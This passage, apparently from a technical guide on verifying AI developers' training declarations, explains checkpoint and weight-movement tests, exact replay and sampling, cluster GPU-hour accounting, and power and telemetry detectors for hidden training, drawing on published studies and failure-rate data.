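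This test can also help detect mislabelled reinforcement learning. Suppose again that the last 5,000 steps of the example run were reinforcement learning and that the developer replaced the logged loss with a calculated curve. To pass the test, the four real checkpoints from steps 246,000 to 249,000 would need losses on the declared text that match the curve, which is unlikely to happen by chance. But the developer could instead measure those losses and write them into the log, so a match doesn't rule out mislabelling.

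A related check also uses data from before the checkpoint. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes earlier methods that rely on language models temporarily overfitting recent training text. The loss on the last few batches before a checkpoint should then be slightly lower than on the next few. This can support the claim that the model saw the declared text, but Liu and Sharma object that it doesn't rule out additional, undeclared text.

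### How far the weights can move

Adam's update rule limits how far each weight can move in one step. At each step it updates the two running averages in the optimizer state, m for the gradients and v for their squares, and then the weight:

- m = β₁ × previous m + (1 − β₁) × gradient
- v = β₂ × previous v + (1 − β₂) × gradient²
- change in the weight = −learning rate × m ÷ √v

These formulas leave out a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly older gradients fade from the averages. If all the gradients become ten times larger, so do m and √v, and the change in the weight stays the same. According to Donaghy and colleagues, the learning rate is the main influence on the size of an update.

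Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who introduced Adam in 2014, gave two bounds for the change in one step:

- at most the learning rate, if 1 − β₁ ≤ √(1 − β₂)
- at most the learning rate × (1 − β₁) ÷ √(1 − β₂), otherwise

They associated the larger bound with the extreme case of a gradient that had been zero at every step before the current one. Language model developers commonly use β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, as Donaghy and colleagues did. The smaller bound applies at these values, so with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a weight could move by up to about 0.3 in 1,000 steps.

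Kingma and Ba's bounds are good guides, but a weight can exceed them. Suppose β₂ is 0.999 and a gradient stays at zero for a long time, then takes the same value ten times in a row. By the formulas above, the tenth update is 6.5 times the learning rate, although the bound is 3.16 times. A strict limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products:

largest change = learning rate × (1 − β₁) ÷ √((1 − β₂) × (1 − β₁² ÷ β₂))

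| β₂, with β₁ = 0.9 | Kingma and Ba's bound | Strict limit | Strict limit for 1,000 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 × learning rate | 1.17 × learning rate | 0.35 |
| 0.999 | 3.16 × learning rate | 7.27 × learning rate | 2.2 |

In AdamW, weight decay also moves each weight, shrinking it at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.1 and the same learning rate, this shrinks a weight by about 3 percent over 1,000 steps.

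The auditor adds up the declared learning rates between two checkpoints, multiplies the sum by the strict limit and checks whether any weight moved further than the result, after allowing for weight decay. If one did, the declared schedule or optimizer settings can't be right for that interval. The test requires no training chips, only time to read the files.

On the example run's plateau, the learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the sum for 1,000 steps is 0.2. This limit is very loose, because a weight whose gradients pointed up and down at random would typically move only about √1,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.006. A developer who had declared half the true learning rate would therefore probably pass. The test is much sharper at the end of the run. In the last 1,000 steps, the declared rate falls from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to zero, so the sum is only 0.002. If the rate had really stayed at 1 × 10⁻⁴, as in the previous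 section's example of an incomplete decay, even a weight with random gradients would typically move by 0.003, and many weights would exceed the limit.

At this precision, the auditor needs the 32-bit copy of the weights saved with the optimizer state. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.008 apart, so rounding alone could make a weight seem to change by more than the limit allows. The limit applies only to weights that Adam updates. In Donaghy and colleagues' model, for example, the program recalculates certain scaling factors from the weights at every step, and these could change by more than the limit. Other optimizers need their own limits. Some developers also give different groups of weights different learning rates, so each group needs its own limit.

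Too little change in the weights is harder to interpret. Donaghy and colleagues found that their model's input embeddings hardly changed after about 250 billion of its 400 billion tokens, while other weights kept changing. But if two checkpoints a thousand steps apart are identical, no training happened between them. The auditor should also compare the final checkpoint with the model the developer deployed. If the developer claims to have done only pretraining, the two should be identical except for file format, and any other difference means that someone altered the weights after the declared run.

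The auditor can also compare the optimizer state with the logged gradient norms, which takes little computation. The sum of v over all the weights is a weighted average of the squared gradient norms of recent steps, and with β₂ = 0.95 about 95 percent of it comes from the last 60. The auditor can calculate the same average from the log if it contains the norm for every step. If the logged norm had been steady at 0.13, for instance, the sum should be about 0.017. The auditor also has to apply any cap that the program placed on the norm. Donaghy and colleagues' program capped the norm at 1.0 on only 0.16 percent of steps after warm-up, so in such a run the cap would rarely matter.

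### Replaying a stretch of steps

For a replay, the auditor loads a checkpoint, trains for the declared number of steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A replay checks the learning rate, batch size, data and training code together. It can also expose the errors that the curves and movement limits miss, such as a peak learning rate that is wrong by a constant factor. The auditor needs much more than the weights:

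| What replay needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Optimizer averages and step counter | The first updates have the wrong size and direction |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | The weights move too far or too little |
| Random-number state | Dropout and other random choices differ |
| Position in the data | The model trains on different text |
| Code, software versions and arrangement of chips | Rounding differs, or the calculation itself does |

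Xia and colleagues warn that plausible-looking weights are no substitute for this state. The data position can consist of several values. In Donaghy and colleagues' run, it includes the number of documents taken from each source, the number of passes through each source, the state of the generator that picks the next source, and any leftover text that has not yet filled a sequence.

Replaying 1,000 steps of the example run would take 14.5 minutes on all 512 chips, or about 124 GPU-hours. One node would need about 15 hours. The auditor can compare the loss with the log from the first step, but can't check the weights until the replay reaches the next checkpoint, 1,000 steps later.

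To judge how close the weights are, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use a ratio:

error = distance between replayed and recorded end weights ÷ distance the weights moved in the replay

An exact match gives 0, and a recorded checkpoint unchanged from the start gives 1. Honest replays usually give slightly more than 0 because of rounding. Nguyen and colleagues replayed parts of one of their own runs and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they found.

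If the example run's log kept both versions of the 400 steps that the program repeated after the crash, the gap between them gives an estimate of this error without any extra training. It shows how quickly two genuine calculations of the same steps drift apart on the developer's own cluster. Donaghy and colleagues similarly checked, after each restart of their seven-segment run, that the repeated steps produced the same hashes as before.

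### Why an honest replay can differ

Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of the numbers affects the sum. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. It would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it first added the two 0.4s to get 0.8, adding 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101. A training step contains huge numbers of such sums, and the small differences affect every later step.

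Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain why the order differs between types of chip. A GPU divides each calculation among thousands of parallel threads, and the division depends on the number and size of its processing units. Differences in memory speed can also change the order. When they trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same seed, software and data order, the weights drifted further apart as training went on.

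Even chips of the same type can give different results when they are arranged differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model split across two GPUs with the same model split across four. Some of the predicted tokens changed, and 18 times as many changed in a 4-bit number format as in bfloat16. An auditor who replays a 512-chip run on a single node may therefore get different results from the original run.

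Two small projects illustrate the resulting false alarms. In *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026), a study of a protein model, one archived result was −0.064 and an archived replication gave +0.623. In controlled reruns with the same inputs, two consecutive runs on a V100 gave exactly −0.064 and two on an H100 gave exactly +0.623. An auditor with only an H100 might have concluded that the original record was false. In the robotics paper *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), one training run moved from an A100 to an A10 and back. Each change of chip left a small numerical break, though resuming was otherwise exact. An auditor should check the scheduler's node list for such moves before choosing a stretch to replay.

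The word "reproducible" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its training software, applies it to runs that follow the same path with the same seed, settings, hardware and software. Donaghy and colleagues call that property determinism and reserve "reproducible" for results that match bit for bit on different hardware. The auditor should ask which property the developer means and, if it is only the first, replay on the original type of chip.

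### Making the replay exact

If the replay matches the record bit for bit, the auditor needs no tolerance and can compare short hashes instead of whole checkpoints. Srivastava and colleagues get exact matches across chip types by removing rounding differences. The developer computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of these differences.

Two nearly equal results can still round differently if they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one chip calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. So the developer also records which way it rounded each value near a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way wherever the two results would otherwise differ. The auditor repeats the whole run and compares hashes of the checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first pair that doesn't match.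 With the example run's 251 checkpoints, this would take about eight comparisons.

The method produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million, on every pair of the three GPU types. It made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times slower for the auditor. Storage is a larger obstacle. The language model's record took about 18 megabytes for a step of only 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, the example run would produce about 147 gigabytes a step, or 37 petabytes in total, and its larger layers would require more. But the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded choices per step, so better predictions of which ones matter could save a lot of space.

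Donaghy and colleagues do without this record by fixing the order of every sum on all hardware. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. They used 48 H100s, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and produced a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a single step on one machine, even one with an ordinary processor or an Apple chip, and compare the hash. No single machine could repeat the whole run in a reasonable time, so they want many volunteers to check different steps.

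This exactness makes training much slower. Rhyner and colleagues put Open-1B's runtime at 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary bfloat16 training. The run took 27.8 days of active training, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. That is slightly more than the example run used for its steps, although the example run did eleven times as much computation. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, Open-1B's MFU was only about 3 percent. An auditor who relied on the throughput check alone might have suspected that the chips were also doing other work.

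Rhyner and colleagues found a method that requires less computation for MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Its numbers have so few digits that a chip's 32-bit sums are often exact in any order. Their system checks whether each result is guaranteed to be exact and, if not, recalculates it exactly. In 200 training steps on a model with 8 billion parameters, the system produced identical weights and optimizer states on AMD and Nvidia chips, and also on AMD chips when the researchers changed how the chips shared the work. The exact calculation added 12 to 61 percent to the step time for larger inputs and up to 77 percent for smaller ones.

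Developers have their own reasons to want exact replay. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, including engineers at ByteDance, uses bit-for-bit comparisons to find faults in production training, because differences in loss and gradient norm are noisy and reveal little about the cause. An auditor could ask whether a developer already has such a tool.

### Choosing which steps to replay

Replaying a sample of the run takes much less computation than repeating all of it. This idea comes mainly from Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them, and the verifier repeats some of the intervals, prioritizing those with the largest weight updates. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later work found that a dishonest developer could pass this check with less computation than honest training requires.

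If the auditor draws steps at random once the records are final, the developer can't know in advance which ones to compute honestly. If an auditor draws s of N steps and k of them are false, the chance of drawing at least one false step is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

Xia and colleagues calculate that checking 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5 percent chance of catching at least one false step if 1 of the 200 is false, a 23 percent chance if 5 are, and a 41 percent chance if 10 are.

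In the example run, the smallest unit the auditor can fully check is the interval between two checkpoints. If the last 5,000 steps were reinforcement learning, 5 of the 250 intervals would be falsely declared. Replaying 10 random intervals would take about 1,240 GPU-hours and have only a 19 percent chance of catching the false declaration. To reach 95 percent, the auditor would have to replay 112 intervals, almost half the run. A better approach is to replay the last few intervals, since a change of training method is most likely near the end, and a random sample of the rest.

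Xia and colleagues' system, ReplayAudit, uses the log to choose more promising steps. It ranks the steps by changes in loss and the size of the weight updates, then draws about 80 percent of the sample from the top 15 percent. In six 200-step runs with 7-billion-parameter models, the top 15 percent contained 9 of the 15 steps with a quadrupled learning rate but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates.

They then measured how long audits took when each sample was large enough to include a false step with a probability of at least 90 percent:

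| Planted fault in a 100-step run | Steps checked, random sample | Steps checked, log-guided sample | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps with four times the learning rate | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| 10 steps with four times the learning rate | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The savings are hard to carry over to a real audit because Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes using their knowledge of where the faults were, and they timed the audits on one honest run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The developer also supplies the numbers used for the ranking. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, a random draw of ten steps included one with a false update size. The developer had reported zero, but the replay gave 0.085.

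ReplayAudit requires exact replay on matching chips and software. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. The settings needed for exact replay and the record-keeping together slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 percent, depending on the sequence length. All these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, so the checkpoints were far smaller than in pretraining.

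Nguyen and colleagues measured how much an auditor can learn without any replay. Their system, SciCheck, first compares statistics of the gradients and weights with those of a run that the verifier trained. It then replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps. Their test cases included runs whose developer had skipped 10, 30 or 50 percent of the training and filled the gap in the record with copied statistics.

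The statistics hardly helped detect these fabricated runs. When Nguyen and colleagues paired a random fabricated run with a random honest one, each of three detectors ranked the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The curve-fitting tests in the previous section have the same weakness.

Replay worked far better when enough of the run was fabricated. If a share f of the segments is fabricated and every fabricated segment fails, the chance that a run passes k checks is at most (1 − f)ᵏ. With ten checks, this limit is 35 percent for f = 0.1 and 3 percent for f = 0.3. In the full experiment, the share of runs that passed was 31 to 47 percent with a tenth of the segments fabricated, 2 to 4 percent with three-tenths, and zero with half. To catch at least 95 percent of runs with a tenth fabricated, the verifier would need to check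 29 segments.

SciCheck worked less well on one type of image model because the model's calculations varied slightly with each replay. The tolerance had to be as high as 0.84 in one case, and SciCheck still rejected 4.4 percent of the honest runs. Because the verifier also does its own training run, checking takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the training once, although the replay itself took less than 1.5 seconds for these tiny models.

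### Checking updates during the run

Liu and Sharma move the replay into the training run. Their program records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the optimizer state and the data. After recording an update, the program randomly selects whether to repeat it immediately and compare the results, usually doing so for 1 percent of updates. A verifier later reads the resulting certificate and checks that the released model matches it, without repeating the training.

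A 1 percent sampling rate has only a 1 percent chance of catching a single false update, but a 95 percent chance of catching at least one if there are about 300. If the developer had declared the 5,000 reinforcement learning steps in the example run as pretraining updates, the program would almost certainly detect it. Replaying ten intervals has only a 19 percent chance. Sampling does better because the program draws individual steps from throughout the run.

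On a language model with 2.02 billion parameters, trained on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. This low overhead depends on a strong trust assumption. The program that makes the draws and signs the certificate runs on the developer's own machine in deliberately obscured form, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't imitate it, extract its code or change it without invalidating the certificate. A cryptographic proof could replace this assumption, but they chose the obscured program because it is faster.

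Like the rounding record and the sealed records of the other systems, this certificate has to start when the run starts. An ordinary past run like the example has none of these records, so the auditor has to work with the saved checkpoints and a tolerance.

### How far the tests reach

| System | Largest training test | Main cost reported |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million parameters, fine-tuning | Training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower |
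| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion parameters, full pretraining | 5.2 to 6.8 times the usual runtime |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 200 steps | 12 to 77 percent more time per step |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion parameters, 300 steps of LoRA | 13 to 50 percent more training time at 7 billion parameters |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 parameters | Verification costs 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining |
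| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion parameters, two GPUs | Up to 19 percent more training time |

Open-1B is the only one in this group that is a complete pretraining run of a language model with more than a billion parameters. It used about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP on 48 chips. Pretraining the 2024 models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 850 and 9,400 times as much compute, with Llama using up to 16,384 chips. The example run is closer to the tested range, but no one has yet reported an exact replay of a complete run that size.

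## Accounting for every job on the cluster

The tests so far, including replays, all start from a run that the developer has declared. If the developer later trained the final checkpoint on agent tasks in an undeclared job, that job would have its own number, folder and log, so the auditor could replay the declared run exactly and find all its records in agreement without learning about the other job. To find out whether the developer left out a run, the auditor has to account for everything the chips did.

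### The account and its records

The auditor chooses a set of chips and a period, then checks whether the known uses add up to the hours available:

chips installed × hours = job GPU-hours + idle time + maintenance + residual

If the developer claims "pretraining only", the period checked should run from the first declared step until the model's release, because further training could have happened at any time in between.

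*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a strict version of this account, meant to prove a negative claim such as "we trained no model above this number of FLOP". The developer provides a verifiable receipt for every workload without revealing its content. The receipts have to show that no workload contributed to such a run and that together they add up to the data centres' full capacity. Ordinary clusters don't issue such receipts, so the auditor has to fill in each term from everyday records:

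| Term | Main record | Record to compare it with | Common honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | Inventory with serial numbers | Purchase invoices, a count on site | Replaced chips remain on the list |
| Hours | Dates each node entered and left service | Delivery and installation records | The count starts at delivery, before the node worked |
| Job GPU-hours | Scheduler totals for all users | The cloud provider's billing | The export omits requeued jobs |
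| Idle time | The scheduler's history of node states | Power readings | One record counts reserved nodes as idle, another as busy |
| Maintenance | Repair and upgrade tickets | Times when the scheduler marked nodes as down | Staff close tickets days after the repair |

If the developer calculates idle time by subtracting jobs and maintenance from the total, no time will be left unaccounted for, whatever the chips did. Slurm can report separately how long nodes were allocated, idle or down, so the auditor should ask for those figures.

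### A residual of 7 percent

Take an invented cluster of 2,048 H100s over 30 days:

| Term | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available: 2,048 × 24 × 30 | 1,474,560 | 100% |
| Jobs | 1,180,000 | 80.0% |
| Idle time and maintenance | 190,000 | 12.9% |
| Residual | 104,560 | 7.1% |

A residual of 7 percent could pass for untidy bookkeeping. But at 40 percent utilization the example run's steps took about 30,900 GPU-hours, so the residual could hold 3.4 runs of that size, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The same percentage represents very different amounts of computation on other clusters:

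| Chips | 7% of 30 days, in GPU-hours | Example runs it could hold | Share equal to one example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25,800 | 0.8 | 8.4% |
| 2,048 | 103,200 | 3.3 | 2.1% |
| 16,384 | 825,800 | 26.7 | 0.26% |

The auditor should therefore set the tolerance in FLOP, starting from the smallest run that would matter, and then convert it:

largest acceptable residual in GPU-hours = FLOP of that run ÷ (3,600 × peak FLOP per second × highest credible MFU)

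The formula uses the highest credible MFU because a more efficient run needs fewer GPU-hours. At 50 percent MFU, a run the size of the example would need 24,700 GPU-hours, so the residual on this cluster would have to stay below 1.7 percent. This limit applies to the whole period under audit, because allowing a residual that large every month would leave room for twelve such runs in a year.

For reinforcement learning, the GPU-hours of real runs are a better basis for the tolerance, because generating answers takes so much of the time. The earlier rough estimate for an R1-style stage on a model with 7 billion parameters was 7,700 GPU-hours, or 0.5 percent of this cluster's month, which eleven chips could supply in 30 days. Few sets of tickets and node states are likely to be accurate to within eleven chips out of 2,048, so this kind of account could rule out a second pretraining run much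 more easily than a stage of reinforcement learning.

The hours from a hidden run could also be counted under one of the other terms. The idle and maintenance hours are enough for six runs of the example's size, and the job hours are enough for 38. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the hours are labeled correctly, as well as evidence for the totals.

### Compute provisioning audits

If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own records of how many it supplied. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits" based on these records to help enforce US export controls. The government could, for example, let foreign cloud providers buy advanced chips only if they limit how much computation they sell to certain customers. As of July 2026, the export rules did not directly regulate cloud access.

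The audit would have four steps:

1. The provider collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, with utilization or power readings if it has them.
2. It estimates the customer's computation from the number of chips, their active time and their utilization, as in the European Commission's hardware-based method.
3. It adds up the customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed.
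4. Twice a year, it reports the totals to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, or to accredited auditors.

The third step is the most useful for checking a training declaration. A customer has to pay for a job whether or not it declares the job to an auditor, so an undeclared job on rented chips should appear in the provider's total. The comparison is much weaker if the developer owns the cloud company.

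The second step, converting GPU-hours into FLOP, can introduce large errors. If the provider can't measure utilization, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a default value. For the invented cluster's 1,180,000 job hours, assuming 50 percent utilization instead of 40 would add 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than nine times the example run. Scher and Thiergart point out a similar problem with the calculations that chips repeat to save memory, since a data centre might declare a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. It is safer to reconcile the records in GPU-hours and convert only the residual into FLOP.

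Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' effectiveness as medium, which means the audits offer meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around them. This rating is their judgement, not a test result. They also acknowledge that most of their proposed mechanisms involve some trust in the exporter or chip owner, who could supply false documents.

### What a power meter can rule out

An auditor could also install a meter on the power supply, which would produce a record that the developer doesn't write. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden computation such a meter would leave possible. In simplified form, they start from this equation:

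energy = energy per operation × operations + overhead

The meter measures only the total energy. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation in one 16-bit format varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the values the chip was multiplying. The same amount of energy could therefore power almost twice as much computation in one case as in another. The overhead varied too, with an idle card drawing between 63 and 96 watts.

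Kimpson and colleagues express hidden work as a share of the card's capacity, which is the most work it could do in the declared number format during the period. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the card runs faster in shorter formats. This upper limit combines several worst-case conditions that perhaps no real schedule could meet all at once. In measured pairs of runs that used equal energy, hidden work reached 0.41 times capacity.

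The limit falls if the auditor knows more:

| What the auditor knows or assumes, cumulatively | Upper limit on hidden work |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, measured by re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two measured parts of a language model | 0.071 |
| The card was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold card | 0.059 |

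The last three values also depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock speed is currently deployable, and without it the limit stays near 1 even if the auditor re-runs the declared work. The best protection is declared work that fills the card's whole capacity, because the limit is then zero.

All the measurements come from A100s and their built-in energy counters, and the paper gives no limit for a whole facility. Even if 0.059 applied to the invented cluster, it would leave room for 3.1 × 10²³ operations in 30 days, about seven times the example run's computation.

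### Recognizing training in facility power

A meter may be more useful for identifying what kind of work the chips did. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the repeated drops in power that training causes. In each training step, the chips compute, then draw less power while they exchange gradients. This cycle typically takes about a second, and would take 0.87 seconds in the example run.

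Their program divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in every frame. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly between frames. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide, it detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows. The simulations compared training runs with a data centre that mainly ran inference, which means using trained models to answer requests.

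The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. An ordinary utility meter that records a value every 15 minutes would miss the rhythm.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding training. The most effective one hid it in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows, but a test that combined a whole day's windows still caught 87 percent of those runs. In a small training experiment, training disguised this way took 93 percent more computation to reach the same loss. The combined test was also designed to wrongly flag an honest operator only 0.1 percent of the time, whereas testing each of a day's 288 windows separately, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, would produce about three false alarms a day.

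These results need confirmation in a real data centre, especially because Kimpson and colleagues had no measured data to check their model of inference power against. Other machines with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector. It searches between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, but DeepSeek-V3's steps take 19.9 seconds each, which is about 0.05 cycles a second. An auditor might therefore need to search lower frequencies with longer frames.

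On a cluster that also does declared pretraining, an alarm wouldn't show which run caused it. The method would be most useful for periods when the developer lists the chips as idle, under maintenance or running inference.

### Chip telemetry and current probes

GPUs have built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models. They trained a classifier to distinguish training from inference and other work. It was 98.2 percent accurate, with a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. It detected 43 to 87 percent of training that used the hardest disguises when it had not seen the particular disguise before. When disguised training was spread over several GPUs, it detected at least 99.6 percent.

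The main weakness is that the operator controls the software that reads the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that an operator could forge the readings or replay those of a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and monitoring software that can prove nobody has altered it. Without these protections, the developer controls the telemetry as well as the scheduler's job list, so a match between them would be weak evidence, though the telemetry could still expose a careless false label.

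Gargiulo and Kulp avoid this problem by clamping an external current probe around the power cables of an H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a similar probe but fits the detector only to permitted work, in this case idling and inference. The detector raises an alarm when the current looks different from that of permitted work. It caught all 188 episodes of training interspersed with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

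| Study | Source of readings | Result without disguise | Hardest disguised cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96% detected | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs after a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
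| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of GPU current | At least 99.9% of training windows detected | The same, across five disguises |

Probes require physical access. False alarms could also overwhelm an auditor on a large cluster. Kimpson's detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held, the invented cluster's 190,000 idle and maintenance hours would produce about 21,600 alarms. The detector can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording the permitted work.

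None of the four studies treats reinforcement learning as a separate class. Much of a reinforcement learning job is inference, because the model has to generate answers. An auditor would therefore have to test these detectors on reinforcement learning jobs before using them to check the claim "pretraining only".

### Mislabelled jobs, split runs and unlisted chips

If a developer runs hidden training under a false label, the account still balances because the GPU-hours count as job time, so the auditor has to look at what the job produced. An inference job reads weights and writes answers, while a training job normally saves checkpoints. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a series of new 98-gigabyte files, or 14-gigabyte files if the job saved only weights, would contradict an "inference" label.

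Reinforcement learning labelled as evaluation is harder to recognize, since both involve generating and scoring answers. The number of GPU-hours may help distinguish them. The example run's 50 evaluations took 427 GPU-hours, so an "evaluation" job that took 7,700 should have produced far more test results.

A developer could also split a run across several sites. If it divided the 7,700 GPU-hours equally among four clusters like the invented one, each would contribute 1,925, or 0.13 percent of its GPU-hours for the month. The accounting for any one cluster would not reveal the split. But the developer would have to move weights between the sites, which could leave transfer logs and copies of the same file shortly before each job started. If it rented the chips, it would also have paid several providers.

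Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information about customers, as financial institutions do to detect fraud. Rahman and Tajdari add that this works only if each provider can recognize training on its own chips. An auditor of a single developer can start from the developer's total spending on computing and request records from every provider it paid. Using several providers is not suspicious in itself, since honest developers do it too. The tolerance should apply to the developer's total across all providers.

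Chips missing from the inventory don't unbalance the account, because their capacity and their jobs are both left out. They may still show up in purchase invoices, delivery records or the building's power use. Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 512 unlisted chips could add 358 kilowatts, not counting cooling.

Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the inventory, allowing for normal replacements. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a cluster of 2,048 chips would have about nine replacements a year, so dozens of unfamiliar serial numbers would need an explanation.

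The inventory may also list chips that are no longer there. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme replaced servers that had already left with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking that the equipment works and that the labels show no signs of tampering. Scheduler records can also help, because a listed node that ran no jobs for a month may not be a working server.

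None of these checks would find chips in a separate building that the developer never mentioned. Baker and colleagues suggest that states search for such chips using whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. But Baker and colleagues are considering violations much larger than the 7,700 GPU-hours, which a single server with eight H100s could supply in 40 days.

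## Telling honest discrepancies from suspicious ones

Even an honest training run is likely to fail some of the tests described so far. Machines crash, engineers change settings mid-run, and staff delete old files to free space. The auditor needs to know how many discrepancies honest runs usually have and what traces an innocent cause would leave in the other records.

### How often honest runs break down

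*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) covers 4 million jobs run on two Meta clusters over 11 months. On the larger cluster, 60 percent of jobs completed, 24 percent stopped because the program reported an error, and 10 percent stopped because Slurm gave their nodes to a higher-priority job. Infrastructure failures affected only 0.2 percent of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7 percent of GPU time, because a job on many nodes has more parts that can fail.

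The auditor can compare runs of different sizes by counting failures per 1,000 node-days. A node-day is one server in use for one day. The example run's jobs held 64 nodes for 84 hours, or 224 node-days. Other rates in the table are reported failure counts divided by node-days, assuming eight chips per node. The sources define failures somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough.

| Run or cluster | Reported failures | Per 1,000 node-days | Expected in the example run |
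|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's larger research cluster | Average rate | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Meta's smaller research cluster | Average rate | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Meta's later run on 32,000 GPUs | Average rate | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| OPT-175B | About 105 restarts in two months | 14 | 3.2 |
| BLOOM | 1 or 2 GPU failures a week | 3 to 6 | 0.7 to 1.3 |

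The Llama figure comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which also counts 47 planned interruptions, for a total of 466. The later Meta run appears in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). At these rates, zero or one crash in the example run is normal. Five would be unusual at any of them except OPT-175B's, but rates vary over time. On Meta's larger cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days.

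An auditor should check a published average before using it as a tolerance. Kokolis and colleagues also report that jobs on 1,024 GPUs (128 nodes) ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures. But their failure rate of 6.5 implies about 29 hours for jobs of that size, and they give around 10 hours for jobs four times as large, which should fail more often. An auditor who scaled the 7.9-hour figure to the example run would expect five crashes instead of one or two.

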